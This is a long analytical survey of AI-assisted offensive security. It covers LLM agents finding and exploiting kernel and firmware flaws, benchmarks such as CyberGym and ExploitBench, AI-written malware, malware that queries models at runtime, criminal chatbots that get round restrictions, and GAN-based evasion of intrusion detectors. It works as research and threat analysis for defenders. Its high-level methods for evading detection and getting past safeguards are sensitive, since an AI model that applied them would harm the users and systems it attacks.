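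Attackers would probably need physical access to exploit the flaws in U-Boot and Barebox, whereas the flaws in GRUB2 could let them bypass Secure Boot. The maintainers of all three programs released fixes in February 2025, before Microsoft published its findings. Updating boot software is risky, though, because a faulty update can leave a device unusable.

Later systems had agents do more of the searching. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) presents FirmHive, in which agents divide up a device's firmware files and follow connections between them. It identified 1,802 vulnerabilities in real firmware, about one and a half times as many as the best existing tools, with a precision of 71 per cent. That is much higher than Microsoft's one in five, although Microsoft counted only flaws an attacker could use.

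An attacker needs more than a list of suspected flaws. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FirmAgent*, point out that analysing firmware without running it, with or without an LLM, produces many false alarms and no working demonstration of the flaw. Their system adds fuzzing to help the agents. Of the three uses, finding firmware flaws comes closest to a step change, because the agents do the searching themselves and firmware is easy to get.

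*AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a commentary from the chip technology company Arteris, reports that none of the disclosed flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, then the most capable models, were in the firmware that starts a PC. None were processor side channels like Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws from 2018 that let programs read data they should not see. But Anthropic had given priority to the maintainers of affected software, so few people may have used Mythos on firmware or processors. The stronger models that took over Zero Energy also came later.

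### Would anyone notice a real attack?

All of these results come from laboratories, contests and authorised searches for flaws. None involved a criminal or government using generative AI to attack someone else's chips or firmware.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that attackers have not used generative AI at this layer. Such attacks are rare, and the attackers best placed to carry them out are governments and corrupt insiders, who have good reason to keep quiet. The attacks are also hard to notice. Measuring a chip's power use leaves no log entry, a hardware trojan may do nothing for years, and malicious boot software runs beneath the programs that would normally detect it.

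Even if investigators found such an attack, they would struggle to tell whether AI had helped. They would not have the stylistic clues that Google found in the zero-day exploit, because a finished chip contains no explanatory notes and a stolen key is the same whether or not a model helped steal it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that AI-assisted attacks on hardware are happening and that they are not. If they are happening, the analyst expects only a 5 per cent chance that the public would know by now. Hearing nothing should then lower the analyst's estimate from 50 per cent to:

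(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49 per cent

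## Operating systems: kernel flaws and gaining higher privileges

The kernel controls which programs run and which memory, files and devices each may use. It also separates user accounts, so that one can't read another's files. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an ordinary program usually gains only that program's rights, but one who exploits a kernel flaw may be able to read everything on the machine and switch off its security software. The damage can spread further in data centres, where programs belonging to different customers may share one kernel.

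Attackers with an ordinary account can look for two kinds of mistake that would give them access to root, the administrator account on Linux and similar systems. The machine's owner may have made one, such as leaving an administrator password in a text file, or the kernel's developers may have made one, which may exist on every machine that runs the same version. Finding an owner's mistake takes patience and a checklist, while finding a kernel flaw has usually taken years of specialist experience. LLMs became useful for finding owners' mistakes about two years before they became useful for finding kernel flaws.

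### Exploiting an owner's mistakes

Happe and Cito (2023) ran the experiment that Yao and colleagues mentioned in their 2023 survey. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, they used a short script to connect GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.

GPT-3.5 routinely gained root, but its choices varied from run to run, and it tended to focus too narrowly on one aspect of the machine. It sometimes requested useful information and then did not use it, which Happe and Cito attributed to poor planning by either the model or their script. Because the machine had several vulnerabilities, the result did not show which kinds GPT-3.5 could exploit.

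*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 12 virtual machines with one vulnerability each. These included weak or reused passwords, passwords left in files, excessive user rights and badly protected scheduled tasks. The model started with an ordinary account and, in most tests, had up to 60 turns to become root. The benchmark excluded kernel exploits, partly because existing tools covered them and partly because they tend to make machines unstable.

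| Attacker | Solved without hints (of 12) | Solved with hints (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, keeping a summary | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0 | 2 |

One conventional automated tool solved one machine, and another solved two. GPT-4-Turbo's unaided score doubled when it kept a running summary of what it had learned instead of a full record of commands and output. Happe and colleagues think this helped because the model also used the summary to note what to try next.

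The comparison with a human is rough because it involved one person with seven years' experience, who had about five minutes per machine and solved one by recognising a password from an earlier machine. The gap between eight and nine is also a single machine. Neither the tester nor any model solved one of the two machines with scheduled tasks, where an attacker has to prepare something and wait for it to take effect.

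Much smaller models can now do this kind of work. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) tested several on a Linux privilege-escalation benchmark, with 240 runs for each version of the instructions. With up to 60 rounds, Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 84 to 89 per cent of runs, depending on the wording of the instructions. Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 31 to 48 per cent, but a version trained for the task reached 90 to 92 per cent. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where no company can cut off the user's access.

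Scores from different papers can be hard to compare, even when the test machines are the same. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) reuses Happe's 12 machines but counts a machine as solved if any of three runs succeeds. Under that rule, a model with a 40 per cent chance of solving each machine in a single run would score 78 per cent on average (1 − 0.6³). This may be a fair measure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the chance of success if the first failure raises an alarm.

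Generative AI mainly saves time for a professional who can already solve most of these machines in an hour. A novice could gain more, though the benchmark did not test novices. In interviews, professional testers told Happe and Cito that they never looked for new flaws when trying to gain higher privileges, because they did not have time.

### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, published in May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described how OpenAI's o3 model found a previously unknown flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. CVE-2025-37899 is the flaw's identifier in a public catalogue. The model had no tools or connection to any machine and only read code that Heelan pasted in.

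Heelan began with a flaw he had already found by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28 (the published figures add up to 102). Nearly four in five of the flaws it reported were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, again 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but its other reports included a new flaw. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. The 100 runs used around 10 million input tokens (words or parts of words).

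The human contribution was large. Heelan chose the code, named the type of flaw to look for, explained how the software worked and could tell the good report from the bad ones. He also realised from the model's new report that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate.

By spring 2026, people had to do much less of the work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had used Claude Code to find several Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could reach remotely. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he told a conference, "I have never found one of these in my life before." Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, assessed five potential flaws from his scan and warned that the hard part of such searches is separating exploitable flaws from noise.

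Anthropic then tested its next model more widely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had scored close to the maximum on their existing benchmarks, so they had it look for unknown flaws in real software. Their system ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws and gave each file to a separate agent. The agents could run the software to check suspected flaws, and another agent screened their reports.

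About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the better guide to what an attacker would spend.

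False alarms also seem to have become less of a problem. Security contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, on all kinds of software, and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89 per cent of them. This result is only loosely comparable with Heelan's figures, because the contractors saw only reports that had already passed the screening.

For almost all of the flaws it found, the model needed no human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it to find ways to take over software remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is closer to evidence of how much the model helps novices than a test in which experts run the agent. But the engineers worked at the company that built the model, and most criminals don't have colleagues like theirs.

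Other companies' tools have found serious flaws too. In July, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) described GhostLock, a flaw that Nebula Security found with its AI system VEGA. Nebula's exploit gained root access in about five seconds and worked 97 per cent of the time. Two weeks later, *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another flaw, found with AI assistance, that gave root access. By September, according to TechSpot (2026), developers were fixing nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws in each Linux kernel release, up from about 500 in earlier years.

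### A thousand kernel flaws for $1.2 million

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes the largest search so far. In a single run, the company's agents found 948 Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become root, wrote a working exploit for each and drafted patches. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents used an unreleased model.

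Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes a process in which scout agents picked out promising code, analyst agents looked for suspicious logic, and other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine. Exploit agents started work only after this step. The scouts narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7 per cent of the kernel's code, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

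Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the agents examined 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. Some of the others, about a quarter of the total, were presumably false alarms. The agents wrote 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct flaws after overlapping cases were removed.

The average cost was $1,279 per exploitable flaw. An earlier run in July, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by nearly 60 per cent in three months, even though Linux developers had been fixing flaws in the meantime. OpenNET compares the $1,279 with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a single exploit of this kind. The comparison is inexact, because prizes are not costs and the $1,279 excludes the salaries of the people who built the system, but the gap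 is still very large.

The human work was designing the system and reviewing its results before sending them to Linux's maintainers. Ten days after the run began, developers had fixed only 61 of the flaws.

OpenAI also studied a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. This suggests that the best models, at least, do more than speed up familiar attacks. However, a criminal could not have repeated the run in November, even with $1.2 million, because OpenAI had not released the model.

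### From a flaw to a break-in

An attacker who finds a kernel flaw still has to turn it into a working exploit. Many flaws only crash the machine, and modern kernels have defences that make the rest hard to exploit. For example, Linux places its code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory may not know which address to target. An exploit may need one flaw to reveal those positions and another to change the data there.

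Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain root access from an ordinary account. They also gave it a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. It judged 40 to be potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those produced a working exploit.

The model did worse at attacking Linux remotely. Many of the Linux flaws it found could be triggered remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of those, because of the kernel's layers of defence. It did succeed against FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, where it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain servers. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited the same flaw only with human guidance. The flaw was easier to exploit because the usual protections did not apply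 in that part of the code.

OpenAI's exploits worked on a standard version of Linux with its normal protections switched on. When the company tried them in the restricted setting of Google's kernelCTF contest, which exposes much less of the kernel to attackers, only 21 of the 948 (about 2 per cent) gained root. Hardening a machine therefore helps a lot. But 21 is still close to the 26 such exploits that all the human contestants of 2026 together had demonstrated there.

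| Search | New flaws | Furthest result shown |
|---|---|---|
| Heelan with o3, Linux | 1 | Flaw identified |
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | Several dozen | Remote crash |
| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD | At least 1 | Full control from the internet |
| Mythos Preview, Linux | Many | Root from an ordinary account |
| OpenAI's October run, Linux | 948 | Root from an ordinary account; 21 exploits also worked in a hardened setting |

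No security team was watching for the attack in any of these tests. Carlini and colleagues think defences that only make an attack tedious may weaken, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that block an action outright to keep their value.

Attackers have probably exploited at least one flaw that was found with AI. The security company Bugcrowd reports that an AI tool made by the firm Theori found Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that gives root access, in about an hour from a single prompt. Techzine reported that attackers had already exploited two of that spring's kernel flaws, apparently Copy Fail and a related one called Dirty Frag. The attackers may not have used AI themselves, since they could have run a public exploit for Copy Fail.

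### How much access mattered

Limited ability held chatbots back in 2023 more than their lack of the direct access to operating systems that Yao and colleagues thought they needed. A short script gave GPT-3.5 such access that same year, but the model still struggled to plan over several steps. Models have since become far more capable, and in 2025 o3 found a kernel flaw without access to any machine.

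Operating systems are also much easier to obtain than chips. Anyone can download the source code of Linux, OpenBSD or FreeBSD and test an exploit on a virtual machine as often as they like without the victim knowing. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, and Anthropic used this to find ways of gaining higher privileges on closed-source desktop systems.

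Access to the victim's own machine still matters, because nearly all the working exploits described here require the attacker to have an account on it first.

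## Software: finding flaws, writing exploits and building malware

An attacker often gets that first account through an application. Web servers, browsers and email programs accept data from strangers, and a mistake in how they handle it can let an attacker in. The attacker then usually wants malware to steal files, lock them or keep access. Generative models can help with both steps, but the evidence that they help a lot is much stronger for finding and exploiting flaws than for writing malware.

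### How a model searches for a flaw

Suppose a program reserves space in memory for a name of up to 64 characters. If it copies in a user's name without checking the length, a longer name will overwrite the data next to it. This memory-safety flaw often only crashes the program, but sometimes an attacker can choose what to overwrite and take control of the program.

To find such flaws, a model reads the code that receives outside data, follows the data through the program and looks for unchecked assumptions, much as a human reviewer does. An agent can also open related files, run the program and try another explanation if the first is wrong. Older tools work more mechanically. A static analyser compares code with known dangerous patterns, and fuzzing tests a program without taking its purpose into account.

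A model can report suspected flaws much faster than people can check them. In Heelan's larger search of the Linux kernel, o3 made about 50 useless reports for every useful one. Researchers therefore require the agent to supply a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. A separate program runs the input and records what happens. Many projects also build a sanitizer into a test copy of the software. This set of checks stops the software with an error report as soon as it misuses memory.

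A hypothetical search shows how much this helps. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws, of which 20 are real, and a person needs half an hour to assess each report. Assessing them all takes 500 hours, or 25 hours per real flaw. If the agent can prove 16 of the 20 real flaws, and two false alarms also pass the check, the person has only 18 reports to assess. That takes nine hours, or about 34 minutes per real flaw. The check discards four real flaws, but most people would accept that loss to save 491 hours.

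Automatic checks only work for flaws that produce an unmistakable sign, such as a program overwriting its own memory, which sets off the sanitizer. A program that shows one customer another customer's invoices still runs normally, so an automatic check will miss the problem unless someone has specified who may see what.

### What CyberGym measures

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of check into a benchmark that several AI developers now use to test their models. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 widely used open-source projects. Google's automatic testing service had found all of them, and the projects' developers had fixed them. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, including its type and rough location. It must then write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one, which shows that the input triggered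 the right flaw rather than another.

Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite. In 2025 the best AI agents reproduced about one flaw in five, mostly those that needed few steps and short inputs. A later results page for Anthropic's models, also titled *CyberGym*, lists much higher scores with one attempt per flaw.

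| Model | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, extended reasoning off | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended reasoning off | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning on | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |

The best score rose from about 330 flaws to about 1,250. Some of the improvement may come from better software around the models, since Anthropic and Wang's team each ran their own tests. The newest flaws in the benchmark date from April 2025, so a 2026 model may also have been trained on the fixes. Wang's team looked for this effect in the models they tested and found no strong sign of it. Even so, a model would need to have memorised many answers for this to explain a rise of 61 percentage points. More capable models have appeared since Mythos Preview, so 83 per cent probably underestimates what AI could do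 by the end of 2026.

A high score means that a model can use a description of a flaw to crash a program. The main task doesn't require the agent to discover that a flaw exists, take control of the program or get past any defences. The task mainly covers programs in C and C++, older languages in which memory mistakes are easy to make. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that memory-safety flaws make up more than 70 per cent of the severe ones in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The share is probably lower in an online shop's software, because those companies make browsers and operating systems, which rely heavily on C and C++.

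CyberGym also varies how much help the agent gets. In the setting with the most help, the agent sees the fix itself, like an attacker who studies a new patch to target people who have not yet installed it. In the setting with the least help, the agent gets only the code and can look for any flaw.

Wang's team used that last setting on 431 open-source projects. They also noticed that some inputs written for the benchmark crashed the fixed versions too, either because the fix was incomplete or because the agent had found a different flaw. Altogether they found 34 zero-days, with agents that scored only about 20 per cent on the benchmark. Even agents with that success rate can be useful to an attacker, who may need only one good flaw in a popular program and can rerun an agent that fails.

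*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) fills some of the gaps with a benchmark of 920 real flaws from 139 projects. It tests whether agents can find a flaw, prove it exists and then write a fix, which makes it a better test of a defender's whole job. It still tests an attacker's work only as far as a proof of concept.

### From a crash to control

Models differ much more in how well they exploit flaws than in how well they find them. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Schneier (2026) cited a UK AISI evaluation in which GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview at finding flaws. GPT-5.5 was generally available, while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Schneier also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well, although its user had to provide more supporting software and guidance.

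On a harder test, Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs the code in web pages. The benchmark awards up to 16 points per flaw and has five tiers. To reach the highest tier, a model must be able to run any command on the target system. With occasional human hints, Mythos Preview reached that tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Their average scores were 9.90 and 5.51 points. No other model reached the top tier.

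The human hints mattered little for Mythos Preview, which still averaged 9.55 points without them, but GPT-5.5 fell to 4.30. The Mythos Preview result counts against the idea that a skilled person will always add a lot to what the model can do. The results also mean that in spring 2026 a criminal with a paid subscription could get help finding flaws that was about as good as anyone's, but much weaker help turning a difficult flaw into an attack. By the autumn, OpenAI had largely closed this gap internally, where its agents were using an unreleased model to write hundreds of kernel exploits.

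ExploitBench focuses on one exceptionally well-studied program. Security experts have examined most other applications much less closely, and many flaws in those applications take less skill to exploit.

### A zero-day that criminals developed with AI

The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 was one of those simpler cases. It bypassed the two-factor check in an open-source administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that several prominent criminal actors had planned the mass attack together.

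CyberGym would not have tested for this flaw, because it was a contradiction in the tool's logic and did not cause a crash. A fuzzer would also have missed it, but a model can read the code, work out what the developer was trying to enforce and spot the exception that defeats it. Google says even the best models struggle with the complicated permission rules of large business systems, so a single contradictory exception may have been fairly easy to find.

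Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, its own model, so it probably did not have their prompts, which it has often used to study other attackers. Its "high confidence" that AI helped both find the flaw and write the exploit is based on the finished code and the type of flaw, so a person could still have found the flaw and only then asked AI for help.

No victims of the exploit are known. Google's short public statement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, says the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack. That leaves open whether the criminals would have gone ahead or had already tried the exploit on somebody. The need for a valid password would also have reduced the number of victims, though by how much depends on how many passwords the group had. The case is good evidence that criminals can now obtain a zero-day with AI's help, but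 it doesn't show how much damage such an exploit does.

The state-backed North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google's analysts think the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Other attackers experimented with giving a model a library of more than 85,000 past flaws so that it would read code more like an experienced reviewer.

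APT45's choice of known flaws is typical. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying in November that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster. Defenders can sometimes stop attackers from using a new flaw, as Google did after its own agent, Big Sleep, helped to find one they were about to use.

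### Malware written with a model's help

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malware by its signature, a pattern that analysts have extracted from earlier copies. A model that can write the same program in many ways can therefore make malware harder for them to recognise. *GPThreats-3* (Botacin, 2023) tested this with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT. GPT-3 had trouble producing a complete malicious program but could write the parts, each in several ways. On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, between 4 and 55 engines detected the malware, depending on the variant.

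That wide range was worrying because an attacker needs only one variant that gets through. But the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is long obsolete and scanning files is only one way modern security software checks for malware. It also monitors what programs do once they start.

Real attackers have since used models to write malware, and investigators often notice because the code contains so many comments. CANFAIL is one of the two malware families with filler code that Russian-linked attackers used in Ukraine. The model's comments in CANFAIL pointed out which blocks of code did nothing, and Google Threat Intelligence Group took this as a sign that the attackers had asked for filler.

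SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a similar find by the security company Huntress, in an intrusion on 3 June 2026. The attacker had a script that listed the users and computers on a company's network. Its title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions did not fully work. The script also contained a placeholder instead of a real server name, several fallback methods for the same task and a lot of coloured text.

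The rest of that attack used ordinary methods. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials, ran the script and copied data out with legitimate cloud tools. A competent attacker could have listed the same users and computers with existing software. AI's contribution was a script that no antivirus company had seen before, so signatures could not detect it.

PolySwarm, a malware-scanning company, relays an assessment by security researchers at Cisco Talos that AI also contributed to more ambitious malware, a rootkit belonging to the criminal group UAT-10147. A rootkit hides other malware from the machine's owner, and this one works inside the Linux kernel, where mistakes easily crash the computer. "Contributed" could mean that AI wrote the difficult parts or only tidied up the code, so it is unclear how much of the rootkit the group could have written alone.

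According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Iranian state group MuddyWater moved from publicly available tools to its own malware, and used Gemini for research while developing it. The group became more capable, but its use of Gemini also exposed it. At one point it asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of its control server and the encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

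### Chatbots sold to criminals

Mainstream chatbots refuse many requests for malware, and in 2023 sellers on criminal forums began to advertise alternatives that supposedly would not. The best known were WormGPT and FraudGPT. The security company SlashNext tested WormGPT that July, and it wrote a persuasive fraudulent email. Writing such an email is much easier than writing working malware, and there is little public evidence that either chatbot could write working malware.

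The sellers of a later product, Xanthorox, advertised it as a custom-built, private AI that would write malware, ransomware and phishing material by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it was a collection of open-source software connected to several commercial products, including Gemini, and not a custom AI. Customers were paying for access to models that other people rent openly, and their requests weren't private because they went to companies such as Google. Google then shut down the accounts behind Xanthorox.

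A product like this may still be useful if it saves the buyer the trouble of setting up the software and getting round a model's restrictions, but it doesn't provide a better model. Google's analysts concluded in February 2026 that criminals struggle to develop their own models and depend on mature ones. The thriving black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's paid AI account, is further evidence that criminals' own chatbots are poor.

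Boasting aside, the adverts promise fairly modest capabilities. Google found in 2025 that nearly every notable AI tool on the forums offered help with phishing, and that many had much the same technical features as conventional criminal software. The pricing was also familiar, with adverts in the free version and subscriptions for extras such as image generation.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

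Most AI-written malware works like any other malware. A few programs instead contact an AI model after they reach the victim's device and use the reply to choose their next action or obtain new code. Google Threat Intelligence Group described six such families between November 2025 and May 2026.

| Family | What the model call added | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code, to avoid antivirus software | No, still in development |
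| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | No, proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to collect documents and system details | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for more passwords and keys on the device | Yes |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and start another program | Probably not, likely proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Decisions about where to tap on an Android screen | No victims named |

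The November report also covered FRUITSHELL, malware that attackers have used in real operations. It contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools but does not call a model to help with the attack.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying an LLM in a live operation. In June 2025 the Russian state group APT28 used it against Ukraine, disguising it as an image generator. While the victim used the program, the malware asked an open-weight model for commands to gather documents, ran whatever came back and sent the results to the attackers. Because such requests are fixed in advance, a programmer could usually write the few commands into the malware instead and avoid the risk of a wrong answer. The main benefit was presumably keeping the commands out of the file, where an antivirus program could recognise them.

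HONESTCUE requests the code for its second stage from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory, so nothing from this stage is saved to disk. The request looks harmless out of context because many legitimate programs download and start other programs. Google's analysts think a single person or small group with limited skills was testing it. PROMPTFLUX was even less finished. One version was supposed to rewrite all of its code every hour, but its author had disabled a self-updating function, and the malware could not yet break into anything.

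A model seems to add more in the two cases where the malware has to deal with something its author could not foresee. QUIETVAULT steals access codes from software developers, then uses AI tools the victim has already installed to look for other secrets, which might be in any file and have any name. PROMPTSPY has to navigate a phone's screen. At first it appeared to use Gemini only to keep itself in the list of recent apps, but Google's analysts found that the same component could pursue other goals. Some of PROMPTSPY's most harmful features don't involve a model. It can replay the victim's PIN or unlock pattern, and it covers the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer so that tapping the button does nothing.

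In September 2026 Cisco Talos described a more elaborate design called CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware that tries to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). It queries up to four commercial AI models about what to do next and carries out the action with the most votes, whereas malware usually receives its instructions from attackers through a command-and-control server. Fetterman argues that this matters because earlier uses of AI made the human operator faster, while CLOSEDQUORUM can continue an attack without the operator present.

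Talos had no confirmation that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM on a victim. The public copy contained dummy account keys, so the researchers worked out the design from the code without seeing the whole system run. Talos linked the developer to posts on card-fraud forums, so the developer seems to be a criminal or at least to know some.

Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that the models choose from a short list of actions, and that the action for moving to another machine had no code behind it. With so few options, a fixed order would probably work about as well as the voting. Malware could also work without an operator long before language models were available to guide it, as Stuxnet did.

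### Cheap malware and visible calls

Sceptics point out that criminals could already buy malware cheaply before generative AI, so they had little need for a machine to write it. Google's study of the forums mostly supports this view, because the AI products closely resembled the older ones. The Huntress case also supports it, because the attacker got into the network with a stolen password, and the script would have been useless without that password.

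The argument falls short because cheap malware is usually shared. Attackers who buy a popular product all run similar code, so once analysts have written a signature for it, security software can detect all of their copies. A model can give each attacker a different program at almost no cost. This is a real gain against organisations that rely on signatures, but a smaller one against those whose security software watches for suspicious behaviour, because actions such as listing every account on a network look odd however the script is written.

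The other sceptical argument is that malware that calls a model can be detected and cut off. Such malware has to contain instructions for the model, the address of an AI service and usually an account key. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a free Talos toolkit that looks for these traces in records about suspicious files, without needing to open or run the files. Talos used it to find CLOSEDQUORUM. The AI company can also close the account, as Google did with PROMPTSPY. Talos lists usage limits, badly formed answers and refusals as further weaknesses, and the risk of refusal would deter most criminals from using a model as a control server.

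However, calls to a model can also help malware avoid detection. The security company Akamai found malware that hid its traffic among ordinary requests to AI services, and it mentions another program, SesameOp, whose operators sent commands through OpenAI's service. A company whose staff use AI all day can't simply block those addresses. CLOSEDQUORUM has the same advantage, since thousands of legitimate applications contact the same four providers. Talos therefore recommends looking for combinations of behaviour, since hardly any legitimate programs contact several AI services while also reading the part of Windows that holds passwords.

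QUIETVAULT avoids some of the traces by using the victim's own AI tools, which are expected on the machine and already have an account. Malware could in principle bring its own model instead, but this would be hard to hide. Even a small model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, more than 100 times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM (16.4 megabytes). Talos's toolkit also searches for signs of models running locally.

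Embedded keys and instructions have so far been a serious handicap for the malware that researchers have caught. Uncaught malware may be less affected, because searching for these traces finds only malware that contains them.

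## Networks: imitation traffic, scanning and intrusion by AI agents

Much of what an attacker does inside a company crosses the network, where the company can monitor it. Attackers therefore want their traffic to look ordinary, and researchers have proposed using generative models to do this. The idea has mostly been confined to laboratory research. AI agents that move through a whole network on their own have progressed much further, as the Zero Energy result showed.

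### Traffic that looks normal

An intrusion detector is a program that inspects network traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. It may compare traffic with patterns from known attacks, or learn what is normal for a network and flag anything unusual. Encryption now hides most content, so detectors rely heavily on features of a connection that remain visible, such as its duration, timing and the amount of data sent. If an accountant's laptop normally sends 50 megabytes a day and one night sends 5 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, the detector can flag the transfer without reading the files.

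Attackers can hope to blend in because a detector has to tolerate some unusual traffic. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones raises about 1,009 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false. Few companies can investigate that many, so their staff make the detector less sensitive, which lets slightly unusual traffic through.

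*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) proposed exploiting this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces examples and the discriminator classifies them. In its scenario, the attacker cannot see inside the detector but can find out how it classifies traffic. The discriminator learns to copy the detector's classifications, and the generator learns to alter malicious traffic so that the discriminator classifies it as normal.

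Lin and colleagues tested the method on NSL-KDD, a standard research dataset in which each row describes one connection by 41 features, such as its duration and the number of failed logins. The generator could change only features that the attack did not depend on. Detection rates fell close to zero for several types of detector. They also varied how many features the generator had to leave unchanged, since an attacker who can change fewer features has fewer ways to avoid detection.

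NSL-KDD is a poor substitute for a modern network because its traffic comes from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force network. Even a perfect score on it would be weak evidence about the detectors companies use now.

Researchers have since tried other generative models. Diffusion models, better known for making pictures, start from random noise and remove it step by step until something realistic is left. LLMs can process a series of packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, much as they process a series of words. Much of this work is meant for defence. Real traffic contains a lot of private information, so people who build detectors want artificial traffic they can share and train on. A generator built for them would not automatically help an attacker, because training data has to look realistic on average, while an attacker needs one particular stream of packets to look realistic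 and still serve its purpose in the attack.

The main objection to results like those of IDSGAN concerns that second requirement. Changing a row in a table is much easier than sending packets that would produce it. The features summarise real traffic and constrain one another. For example, a row with 5 megabytes in 1,000 packets describes an impossible connection, because 1,000 standard packets of at most about 1,500 bytes each hold only 1.5 megabytes. The attacker also can't choose how the victim's machine replies.

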